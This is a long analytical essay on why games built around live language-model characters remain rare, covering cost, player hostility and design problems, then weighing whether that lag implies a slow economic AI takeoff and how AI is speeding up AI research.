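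Undisclosed AI use would distort every comparison between labelled and unlabelled games. Clumsy AI art is easy to recognise, so its makers may as well declare it. A skilled team can rework AI output until nobody can tell, and if it doesn't disclose this, its good game counts as unlabelled. The labelled group would then make AI-assisted games look worse than they are. Nobody knows how common undisclosed use is.

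Hostility is a poor explanation for the shortage of live models. Players in Quantic Foundry's survey were most hostile to AI in the creative parts of a game, including artwork, music and dialogue. Yet developers generate enormous quantities of artwork with AI before release. If hostility doesn't keep them from using AI art, it is hard to see why it would keep them from using live AI dialogue. Bazzaz and Cooper even found reviewers who welcomed AI when it was the point of the game, including one who "loved possibility to hold dialogs with AI".

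Opposition also grew too late to explain the delay. *AI Dungeon* peaked in 2021, and in 2024 fewer than half of the core gamers surveyed by Quantic Foundry were negative about AI-generated quests and dialogue. So for at least three years, a developer with a good idea for a live-generated game faced a far friendlier audience than today's, yet few successors to *AI Dungeon* appeared.

A game with a live model also doesn't need most players to approve. Carless estimates that Steam had about 198 million monthly users in late 2025. If nine out of ten of them refused to play such a game, nearly 20 million would remain, about as many as *Death by AI* attracted in its first three months.

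## The explanation that language models do not make games more fun

Although an audience is waiting, hardly anyone has made a good live-generated game, and Lantz thinks this is because language models are a poor source of fun. He accepts that a game is a bad business when a supplier charges for its main feature, and that most players object to generative AI, but he doubts that either problem would have stopped "a truly compelling new game experience". The timing supports him, since neither falling prices nor the friendlier audience of 2024 brought many such games.

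### Why simple rules are fun

Lantz once found traditional games too mechanical, since only one key opens each door. He hoped that the loose, unpredictable responses of language models would support surreal games with a dream logic. After several years of building with the models, from small experiments to commercial projects, he came to admire the old mechanical logic.

He argues that toys such as sticks and balls are fun because they behave simply and in fixed ways. A ball bounces the same way every time, so a child can learn to catch it off a wall and then invent harder ways to do so. Video games similarly combine a few rules that are trivial on their own into situations nobody planned, which players enjoy discovering and mastering. A language model's first reply is already complex and surprising, so the player has nothing simple to build on. He also thinks that other people are fascinating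 but not fun in themselves ("That's why we have games!"), and that a language model's logic resembles theirs.

That last step leaves more room for language models than it seems to. Charades and poker depend on other people, and they are fun because the rules give people's behaviour a purpose. In *Dungeons & Dragons*, a human game master improvises the story while dice and a rulebook settle the fights. So the argument explains why a bare chatbot is not a game, but a model combined with good rules might still be one. Lantz himself expects someone to find wild new kinds of play eventually.

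His evidence is mostly his own judgement, which can be wrong. He tested a prototype of the idea behind *Death by AI* and found it wasn't fun, but the released game became a hit. His stronger point is that games whose main attraction was interesting AI were rare even before language models. He could name only a handful, such as *The Sims* and a *Lord of the Rings* game with orcs that hold grudges. That kind of AI ran on the player's own machine and offended nobody, so cost and hostility can't explain why it was rare.

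*The Only Way To Win*, Spectre Collie's reply to Lantz, is more pessimistic. It argues that models become duller to play with as they improve, because developers train out the odd mistakes that made early ones funny. The writer, who worked on the *Sam & Max* adventure games, admits to having stopped following the technology, so this is weak evidence about current models. The case against talkative characters is stronger. A passer-by needs only a few memorable lines. If a character is there to give information, endless conversation buries it, and if the character is meant to be evasive, an unpredictable model may mislead the player by accident.

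### What developers ran into

The programmer Ian Bicking made *Intra*, a text adventure full of LLM characters. He saw most AI adventures as collaborative storytelling, in which the model makes up the world as it goes. If the model mentions a mysterious sound behind a door, nothing determines the source of the sound until the player opens the door. In *Intra*, ordinary code keeps track of which room the player is in and which doors are locked, and each character knows only about events in rooms where it was present.

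Players of AI stories can also win by writing as if they had already won. If someone types "I gloat after disarming my opponent", the story makes sense only if the opponent has lost the weapon, so the model tends to accept this. Bicking compares this to a game of "Trope Chess", in which the player forces the model into the desired move. *Intra* counters it by rewriting whatever the player types as an attempt. If the player types that two characters get into a disagreement, the game records only that the player tries to provoke one. The model then answers a fixed series of questions, such as whether the action is possible and how hard it is, and gets a dice roll to help decide the outcome.

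These measures gave *Intra* a consistent world but didn't settle what the player was supposed to enjoy. Bicking could not say what a good player would do better than a bad one, beyond perhaps writing "the perfect sentence". Most video games show players how far off each attempt was, as darts does, but a text adventure is more like a riddle and gives no such feedback until the player solves it. Adding a language model doesn't change that. The model also produced too much. Its characters always had something to say, so lunches with many of them became unmanageable, and it could invent objects so freely that no single object was worth much. Bicking shelved the project with a list of 50 possible improvements, the last of which was to work out what would be fun.

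*Hidden Door*, a commercial story game, controls its model more tightly by building scenes from cards for characters, places, objects and plot directions. Bicking (2025), in *Hidden Door design review LLM driven game*, found that the choices it offered kept returning to his character's etiquette and never changed much. To move the story along, he typed that his character got out of the car to look at some wildflowers. The game used his sentence to generate new choices but didn't carry out the action. He took this to be moderation. It would protect the studio from bad replies, but it removes the main reason to let players type.

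*Large Language Models in Game Development* (2026) is the developers' account of two games they built with live models. The models made play more varied and personal, but the developers had to check the output and calibrate it against the rules to keep the games playable. The paper does not cover players' experience.

### A guard at a gate

Suppose a player has to get past a guard at a city gate. In a scripted game, the player can pay 50 coins, show a pass or choose a lie from a list. A player who fails can see why and come back with more coins.

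If the player can type anything, the simplest design is for the game to use a hidden prompt after each message to ask the model whether the guard is convinced, then act on its one-word answer. pnote.eu's *Off the rails* describes such a prompt for a friend whose party the player has missed. A running score makes progress more gradual. *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one for a student character whose favour starts at 20 and who agrees to help at 100. Each message changes the score by −5 to 15 points, so the player needs at least six good messages.

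For the conversation to have consequences, the game must track its world in detail. If the player types that the captain has sent them to fetch a doctor, the game needs to record where the captain is, whether the guard has spoken to him that evening and whether anyone is ill. It has to store the claim as something the guard believes, not as a fact, since the captain may hear about it in the morning. If the player also claims to be carrying the captain's ring, the game has to check whether they have it. Once the guard gives in, the gate must open, and the guard must remember the player the next day.

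Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Native Games*, describe this as generating and then verifying. The model proposes an outcome and the game checks it against its records. If the two conflict, the game can have the model revise the outcome, or it can ask the player to clarify or fall back on text a writer prepared.

The designer then has to decide how much the game should check. If it checks very little, the player can invent a ring, or an order from the king, and use the same lie at every gate. If it checks everything, the player gets through only by having found the ring, and typing a sentence about it is just a slower way of clicking "Show ring". Free conversation adds something only when the model judges how persuasive the player's words are. But then a player whom the guard turns away can't tell whether the lie was bad or the model misread the sentence. A post in the forum thread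 *What is a "parser" game?* makes this complaint about text adventures that run on LLMs, arguing that players can't work out what they did wrong or what to try next. Companies also train chatbots to be helpful, so a model playing a guard may let players through too easily.

One good compromise is to keep the facts fixed and let the model choose the wording. The guard might have a sick daughter, whom the player can learn about only from someone else in the city. The model then only has to judge whether the player has mentioned her, and the player's skill lies in finding out about her. Detective games work this way, because the culprit and the clues stay the same whatever the player asks. Designers of live-generated games also make this kind most often. Xu and colleagues collected 53 games and prototypes that would not work without their live model. In 17 of them the player mainly investigates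 or interrogates, compared with 14 in which the model narrates a story and 11 in which the player persuades or deceives characters.

### Testing free conversation on players

Hsu and colleagues tested free conversation in a small game about organising a campus festival. They randomly assigned 130 young people either to type freely to characters that ran on GPT-4.1-mini or to choose from written options. One of the seven tasks, persuading a character to approve the festival's budget, was very close to the guard problem.

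The players who typed felt freer but found the game harder work in all seven tasks, and they did not enjoy it more. On average they rated the overall experience 5.65, against 5.82 for the scripted version, a difference that chance could explain. Across the seven tasks, the 95% interval for the model's effect on the experience runs from −0.30 to +0.23 points, so any benefit was small. In the persuasion task the ratings were almost identical, at 5.17 and 5.21. But 17 of the 65 players with written options chose persuasion as the task they would most like to repeat, compared with 7 of the 65 who had argued with the model.

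The experiment can't separate the effect of the model from the effort of typing, and its players spent only one session with a research prototype that ran on a small model. It is good evidence about adding free conversation to a game that already works with menus, which is what large publishers have mostly tried, but weaker evidence about games designed around a model from the start.

### *Infinite Craft*, *Status* and chatbots

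*Infinite Craft* is the most awkward case for Lantz. The player starts with water, fire, wind and earth, and combines things in pairs to make new ones. Its maker, Neal Agarwal, told PC Gamer that the game used a language model, Llama 2, to generate a result when someone tried a new combination (*This browser-based endless crafting game starts you off with fire and water*). The game stores each result, so players in effect explore an enormous set of fixed rules that the model writes one at a time. They can learn these rules and use them to plan, and no human team could have written them all. The game therefore shows that a live model can make a game fun, but it also supports Lantz's premise that fun needs fixed rules.

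The puzzle game *IF:CARGO* (2026) uses a model in a similar way. Players program robots with if-then rules in ordinary language, and the model translates these into a small set of commands that the game carries out the same way every time. Its designers, who tested it with 24 people, point out that players still have to work out whether a failure came from a bad plan or from a sentence the model misunderstood.

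*Status*, a phone game, imitates a social network on which fictional characters post constantly. In *An actually interesting and actually existing game that uses LLM technology*, Buckenham attributes its appeal to people already expecting social media posts to be mostly nonsense, so the model only has to supply "plausible text that's not worth reading properly". Players advance by slowly raising their character's statistics. A model may judge how impressive each post is, but Buckenham thinks a random number generator would work too. That makes *Status* a conventional game with generated text as background, and Buckenham doubts that people will still be playing it years from now.

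Role-play chatbots are clearly popular but may not be games. Xu and colleagues exclude them and *AI Dungeon* because both lack stable goals, rules and ways to win or lose. This definition partly decides the question in advance, because if open-ended storytelling doesn't count as a game, its popularity can't be evidence against Lantz's view.

One reader who replied to Lantz called his search "a bit of a category error". People already play with ChatGPT itself, the reader argued, by asking it silly questions, role-playing in private and having romances with it. This is a new kind of play, though Lantz is right that it hasn't produced a new kind of game. Investors who expected game studios to sell this kind of play were still wrong, because the chatbot companies already provide it.

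### The precedent of procedural generation

Designers may need time to learn how to use language models well. *Minecraft*, the best-selling game to rely on procedural generation, came out in full 31 years after *Rogue*. Part of the delay was due to slow computers, but designers also had to learn what generated levels were good for. In *Rogue*, death ends the game for good, so the player needs a new dungeon for every attempt. A game that people play through once doesn't need that variety, and a random dungeon is usually less carefully designed than a handmade one.

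By comparison, designers have had little time to work with live models. Half of the 53 games Xu and colleagues list date from 2025 or 2026, and designers appear to be learning. Early games used the model mainly to tell stories, while newer ones use it to interpret the player's actions or judge the result. Few successful games let the model generate without restriction. Most combine it with written goals, stored results or checks by the game's own code, which brings them closer to the fixed rules Lantz admires.

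But *Rogue* showed from the start what procedural generation was for, and a genre is named after it. *AI Dungeon* has had many imitators and no comparable successor. Experience with procedural generation has not ended the objections to it, either. Willison (2025) quotes a video in which Felix Nolan argues that the point of a giant game world is that someone made everything in it for a reason. Bicking agrees that a creative work promises its audience some intention, but thinks AI material can keep that promise if a person puts in the work.

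### Missing value and the deployment gap

If Lantz is right, much of the lag is not a deployment gap, because developers have little reason to adopt a feature that doesn't make their games better. Even if the model were free, instant and popular with players, not many more games would have talking characters. This explanation fits optional characters in existing kinds of games well, because free conversation did not measurably increase enjoyment in the festival experiment. It also fits how quickly developers on Steam adopted AI where it saved them work.

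Language models could also fail to make games more fun because they lack an ability that conversation doesn't test. A good game master knows when to refuse a player and when to speed up the story, and keeps track of a long campaign. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, calls level design "fiendish" compared with generating text or images, according to NYU Tandon's *Generative AI won't revolutionize game development just yet*. If so, the lag comes from a limit of the models and will shrink as they improve.

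There is a real deployment gap only if today's models could already support much better games that designers have yet to invent. *Infinite Craft* is the best evidence for this, because it needed only Llama 2, which is far weaker than current models. One more idea that good could be enough to start a genre.

There is still little evidence on games built around a language model. Xu and colleagues describe most of their 53 games as early-stage, although their list marks 34 as released. Steam adds thousands of games every month, so the lack of a great one among so few is weak evidence that nobody can make one. But the count leaves out ideas that designers tried privately and dropped because they weren't fun, as Lantz did with his party game.

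## The case that games foretell a slow economic takeoff

Players are still waiting for something language models have been able to do for years, whether the main reason is cost, fear of what a model might say, hostile customers or weak design. Someone who expects AI to change the economy slowly could treat that wait as evidence, in an argument with four steps.

1. Games are a favourable industry for generative AI. Their material is digital, their makers are technically skilled, governments regulate them lightly and the market is large.
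2. Even so, live-generated play has lagged years behind what the models can do.
3. Most of the economy is less favourable to AI than games are.
4. AI's economic impact will therefore trail its capability by even longer elsewhere than it has in games.

Nobody seems to have published this argument as a whole. Writers on games tend to reason the other way, from the progress of AI to the future of games. Push to Talk's *A Divisive Question* says AI in games is in a "tech demo" era and asks how much the industry would change if AI kept improving exponentially. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls AI a rounding error in everyday life and thinks the revolution could take a century, but he mentions entertainment only as one item in a list that includes family, food and transport. People who expect slow effects usually argue from electricity,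 medicine and self-driving cars. The step from games to the whole economy is an inference that combines their theory with the record of one industry.

### Why games look like an easy case

Game studios used AI in their products and tools long before ChatGPT. Zimran Ahmed of the Wharton business school points out in *Beyond Copy-and-Paste* (2026) that this should have made generative AI easier to absorb than in most industries. Almost everything a studio makes is already a file on a computer. A new feature reaches players as a download, and on a PC it needs no licence or safety trial. If it goes wrong, it usually embarrasses the studio without injuring anyone. The market is also big enough to attract investment.

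Games also test a popular reason for expecting AI to spread fast. The business researcher Andrew McAfee argues that people will feel generative AI's effects sooner than those of steam or electricity, because it spreads over the internet and anyone can use it in ordinary language. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this and disagrees in Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*. PC games already reach players over the internet, and players can talk to an innkeeper in ordinary language, yet talking characters still did not spread. However, McAfee's claim is about general-purpose technologies across the economy, and firms buy tools for different reasons than players buy games.

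### The length of the lag

The lag has lasted seven years if it began with *AI Dungeon* in 2019, four if it began with ChatGPT in November 2022, and less than two if it began in March 2025, by which time dialogue at GPT-4's level had become cheap. The longest count makes the argument look stronger than it is, because early models were weak and expensive. By Davidson's standard for what AI can "readily" do, part of that time was spent waiting for better and cheaper models.

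Three or four years is also short by historical standards. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, yet productivity in American factories did not surge until after the First World War, nearly forty years later. If games have lagged by four years and the rest of the economy takes twice as long, AI would remake the economy in eight years, faster than almost any earlier technology. A defender of the slow-takeoff argument can reply that the lag in games isn't over, so four years is only its minimum length.

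A more serious objection is that developers were quick to adopt AI for making games. Half of new Steam games now disclose AI content, up from about 7% in February 2024. Economic output depends on how people produce things, so pre-generated art and translation may matter more to a growth forecast than characters with AI-generated dialogue.

But that adoption has had little economic effect so far. Most of the extra games have hardly any players, so they add little value for players overall, and the hits labelled as using AI would probably have sold without it. The rapid spread of AI labels is therefore consistent with a slow economic takeoff, though it does rule out the claim that game makers were slow to pick up the tools.

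### Four stages and their speed limits

The best explanation of this gap between use and effect comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because a new capability has to pass through four stages, each with its own speed limit. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion, in their narrower sense, is the change in working practices, organisations, laws and norms that lets people benefit from the product.

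The technology for talking game characters existed by early 2023 at the latest, and most of the obstacles came later. Designers found few good games to build with it, publishers and players hesitated, and in 2026 rating boards, stores and legislators were still working out their rules.

Progress in one stage also depends on lessons from the others. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, published by Second Thoughts, contrasts AlphaZero, which surpassed every human at chess after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars. After about 20 years of development, the cars still did not serve freeways or snowy roads when Newman wrote in 2025, because engineers have to test each improvement in traffic. Making a game fun is more like developing a self-driving car than training a chess AI, since a studio can learn whether people enjoy arguing with a guard only by letting them try.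 But studios get this feedback much faster than Waymo's engineers do, within minutes in the case of *Death by AI*. Slow feedback is therefore a weak explanation for the shortage of live-generated games made by small teams.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study behind those figures estimated that labour productivity rose by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming AI made each assisted hour about a quarter more productive. Newer figures are higher but show the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI reached about 53% of people within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and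 related technologies?* put use at 62% in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users used it daily. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on Census Bureau data, found that 18% of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and 57% of those used it in three or fewer functions.

Since 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor have made their forecast rely even less on doubts about the technology. In September 2025, they argued in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities advance quickly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. They conceded that the whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) kept the exception for self-improving AI and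 acknowledged that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, in November, when they helped to found a research organisation on the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Games fit that pattern, because a computer can check whether a game's code runs but no existing program can check whether a quest is fun.

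Others have applied the same reasoning to AI that speeds up its own development. The trading firm Citadel Securities argues that firms will not adopt a technology any faster because it improves itself, according to Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026). Economic statistics so far show no sign of a boom. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the journalist Derek Thompson shared their view that AI will affect jobs slowly, citing average growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment in occupations that had seemed vulnerable.

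However, these statistics can't distinguish a slow takeoff from the first years of a fast one, because even an AI sector that doubles every year adds little to growth while it is small. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This objection also applies to the four years in which generative AI had little visible effect on games.

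### The electric factory

Hanson reaches a similar forecast from economic history alone. Steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to have large effects because firms had to reorganise their processes and build up the other equipment and skills that make a new technology useful. He expects the same of AI and proposes watching for noticeable effects on output growth or the share of people in work. He admits that he isn't following the technical details and thinks he doesn't need to. But a forecast based only on how past general-purpose technologies spread would be the same even if AI were the first exception.

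The best-known case is electricity. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, used it to explain why computers had not yet made firms much more productive. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories several stories high and placed machines close to the shafts, not in the order of the work. Many of the first owners to buy electric power replaced the steam engine with a large motor but kept the shafts, belts and building, so they gained little. By 1900 there was still hardly any sign that electricity had made business more efficient.

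The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) places the change from shafts to individual motors between 1880 and 1930, and *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!) places the spread of this "unit drive" in the 1920s. Owners could now build lighter, single-floor factories and arrange them to suit the work. They first needed architects and engineers who had worked out the details for many kinds of plant, and training them took time. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the jump in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new way of running a factory.

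Investments in older technology also kept established North Carolina manufacturers from taking full advantage of electricity between 1905 and 1926, according to Damron's *Gains from factory electrification*.

Krugman considers electricity a good precedent but would give equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which happened without radical new technology, and to the information technology boom, which faded disappointingly early. The usual account of electrification may also overstate how much organisation mattered. Early electric power may have been a poor investment for most factories, much as live dialogue may be a poor addition to most games. In that case the owners who waited were sensible, and their delay is weak evidence of how long firms take to adopt something clearly profitable.

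### Rebuilding a studio

Ahmed's study shows what a game studio must do to make a change equivalent to rebuilding a factory. Ahmed's team held 20 interviews, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes, with people at American and European studios, from independents to the largest, all of which already used some AI. Every established studio had begun by giving staff access to a secure chatbot, usually without training. People pasted in questions and copied the answers into their work, which they found helpful for memos and meeting notes. The studios otherwise worked as before, like a factory that replaced its engine but kept its belts.

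Automating a whole process was harder, because the real process often differed from the documented one. Some parts were known only to employees who had reason not to share them, since the only person who knows how something works is hard to replace. Artists worried most. The finance chief of a mobile studio recalled "several crisis meetings" with staff who feared for their jobs. Engineers objected least, partly because their work already consists of spelling out how a process should go.

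Studios made more progress when one person used AI to do work that had belonged to another team. A product manager who needed database queries kept a text file of everything odd about the company's tables and gave it to the model with each request. Over several months, the share of queries that failed fell from 70–80% to about 5%. A finance department that used to wait two or three days for another team's figures learned to fetch them at the push of a button.

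The biggest gains were at studios that had organised themselves around AI from the start. Only three of the 20 studios used AI across the whole team, and all three had done so since their founding. One studio had five technical staff, all generalists. An executive at an early-stage studio said a vertical slice, a short playable sample of the finished game, took four weeks to build and looked like four months' work.

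This evidence is thin because the speed-ups are the studios' own estimates, nobody compared similar teams with and without AI, and a vertical slice is not a released game. New studios are also faster than old ones for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, similar tools gave very different results depending on how the studio worked, as one would expect from David's history of the factory.

In many industries, new firms that organise themselves better push out the old ones, so slow established firms need not hold the industry back for long. This is harder in games because players spend most of their time on old titles. Ahmed cites a finding that 72% of the time people spend playing on PCs, PlayStations and Xboxes goes to titles that are at least six years old. Newer games, including those from the most efficient new studios, compete for the remaining 28%. AI has made games cheaper to produce but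 hasn't made players easier to reach. Narayanan and Kapoor have noticed the same thing in other fields, where AI tends to speed up parts of the work that weren't holding it back.

### Games that take five years

Many of the largest games take five years or more to make, and *Red Dead Redemption 2* took nearly eight. A studio that began a five-year project in 2024 will release it in 2029 and can apply what it learns from players' reactions to a game due in 2034. Meanwhile, several generations of newer models will have replaced those available in 2024. If designers learn how to use live models mainly by releasing games and watching people play, each of the biggest studios can learn from about two games a decade.

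AI could shorten the development cycle, but by less than it speeds up single tasks. Suppose it makes a third of the work on a five-year game four times as fast without speeding up the rest. That third takes five months instead of 20, so the whole project takes 45 months instead of 60. To finish in 15 months, the studio would have to do everything four times as fast, including the meetings where people decide what the game should be.

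Long development cycles don't delay new features in games that are already running. Epic took only 14 months to go from its talking Darth Vader to AI characters on *Fortnite*'s public islands. Most playing time goes to old titles, many of them constantly updated, so a useful live feature could reach a large share of players without a new game. Development cycles therefore explain why new blockbusters have scripted dialogue much better than they explain why live models are scarce in games as a whole.

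### From games to the rest of the economy

The claim that most of the economy is less favourable to AI than games is easiest to defend where mistakes are dangerous or the state is heavily involved, since a studio adding a talking character to a game faces nothing comparable. Newman quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

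But games are harder for AI than much office work in other ways. Nobody can specify in advance what will be fun, whereas a bookkeeping task has a right answer. Many players resent AI in games, but few people care who drafted a letter from their insurer. A new game also has to win players away from games they have played for years, while a firm can adopt a better tool without winning over an audience. If these difficulties matter more than the lack of regulation, much office work suits AI better than games do, and the argument fails for that part of the economy.

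Even if most industries lag longer than games, a long lag is not enough for a slow takeoff. Suppose AI became able, within a year, to double what every industry produces. If every industry then took ten years to adopt it, output would still double in one year, a decade later. If industries instead took anywhere from two to 22 years, spread evenly, the doubling would take 20 years. That would raise annual growth from today's 3% to about 6.5%, far below the 19% needed to double output in four years.

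The argument depends on industries differing widely in how long they take to adopt AI. Games offer some support, since developers took up AI art within about two years and have barely begun to use live AI dialogue. However, that is a difference within one industry, and it doesn't show how much adoption times vary between industries.

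## The case that games say little about takeoff speed

An AI company can use its current model to help build the next one without first persuading players, a rating board or an actors' union. If AI progress comes mainly from that internal work, studios could keep writing all their dialogue by hand for another decade without slowing the capability takeoff. Slow adoption in games would then be evidence only about the economic takeoff, and it may be weak evidence even about that.

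### How AI speeds up AI research

Suppose a researcher at an AI company has an idea for making training more efficient. An AI agent writes the code, runs a small experiment and reports the result. The company builds the ideas that work into its next model. That model writes better code and needs less help with experiments, so it takes over more of the research, and the model after it arrives sooner.

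Few people in this loop have a reason to resist it. In Ahmed's interviews at game studios, engineers objected least to AI, and AI researchers are mostly engineers improving a tool they use themselves. A test can often show them within hours whether a change worked.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Forethought, a research nonprofit that Davidson has since joined, has studied the extreme case, in which AI does all the research and progress accelerates even though the company adds no chips. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. It happens only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency.

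A simplified version of the model shows why that threshold matters. Suppose that doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling of research effort yields 1.5 doublings of efficiency, every doubling of efficiency takes about 21% less time than the one before. If it yields only two-thirds of a doubling, every doubling takes about 41% longer, so there is no sustained explosion.

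### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks with clear answers. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

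The published figure comes from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

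METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One such factor may be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had sped up since 2023, apparently because of these models, which have improved two to three times as fast as others. But reasoning models were already on sale for more than half of METR's comparison period, so they can explain only part of the later acceleration.

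Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and saw only the public version.

METR's view has changed quickly. In May, METR (2026) accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was incapable of research and development in key fields, but criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

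That threshold is for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains it, Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly credit the difference to AI. On 2 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and eight days later it said that it had. Both statements rested on what the company expected of future models, while Cotra thinks METR's figures show that current models had already sped up progress enough to meet it. Anthropic also told investors that it had once failed to notice a large jump in its research speed at the time, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026).

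Doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' work. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If these had contributed equally and the runs kept growing at their old pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally to finding better algorithms. The rate of discovery then rises with the square root of the work done, so tripling it takes nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a speed-up in work of four to nine times at first and perhaps ten times by now, because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

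Products on sale reveal little about whether AI progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone are consistent with steady progress plus a single jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. New games on Steam could not have revealed it, since even someone who tracked every public model could have missed it.

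### Chips, customers and practice

The square root in Cotra's model also limits the loop. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers who got a hundred times as much done would make discoveries only ten times as fast. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that a team with AI agents can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but still needs time on a computing cluster, electricity and clean data to run it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is good evidence against an imminent stall, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's conclusion.

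The loop also depends on the rest of the economy, because somebody has to pay for the chips. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing power (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It has committed to $895.4 billion of future computing, about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. It can sustain this only if its revenue keeps growing fast, as it has so far. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026 (Todd 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Research would eventually slow if businesses stopped buying, but game studios are too small a group of customers for their reluctance to matter.

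In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) questions what a model can learn inside a laboratory. Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they practise, and that for most jobs the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the work. Code is the main exception, because the text is the work itself. For example, people have published plenty of strategy advice for the board game *Dominion*, so a model can write a convincing guide, but training on advice rewards text that sounds good rather than strategies that win.

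Reed argues that simulation can't replace feedback from real-world use, because AI researchers can't score a task they don't yet understand. Companies also learn what customers want only by offering them a product. A closed laboratory would therefore produce systems that do well on tests but disappoint in real use. Reed names this outcome after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. The essay cites a coding benchmark on which human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted.

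Games fit Reed's argument well that slow adoption in an industry keeps AI mediocre at that industry's work. Nobody has data on thousands of players arguing with a guard character and how much fun each of them had, and nobody will until studios release such games. If Reed is right, deployment feeds back into capability, and the lag in games would matter to the capability takeoff after all, though only to a small part of it.

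But the loop at Anthropic runs on coding and research, where Reed concedes that models learn best. METR's result covers mostly tasks with clear answers, so Reed's account and METR's can both be right. Models can also learn something about storytelling from the many people who already role-play with chatbots, even if no studio ever ships a game with AI characters. Reed gives a strong reason to expect broad ability to trail coding ability, but no estimate of how long the delay would last, and Reed doesn't expect the world to look remotely normal in 50 years.

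### A small industry with unusual customers

Many people who buy a game, a novel or a song care who made it, while a firm that buys bookkeeping mainly wants correct books. This gives creative industries a reason to adopt AI slowly that most of the economy lacks. Surveys and experiments on AI in games have produced conflicting results on how much caring about who made a game affects what people buy.

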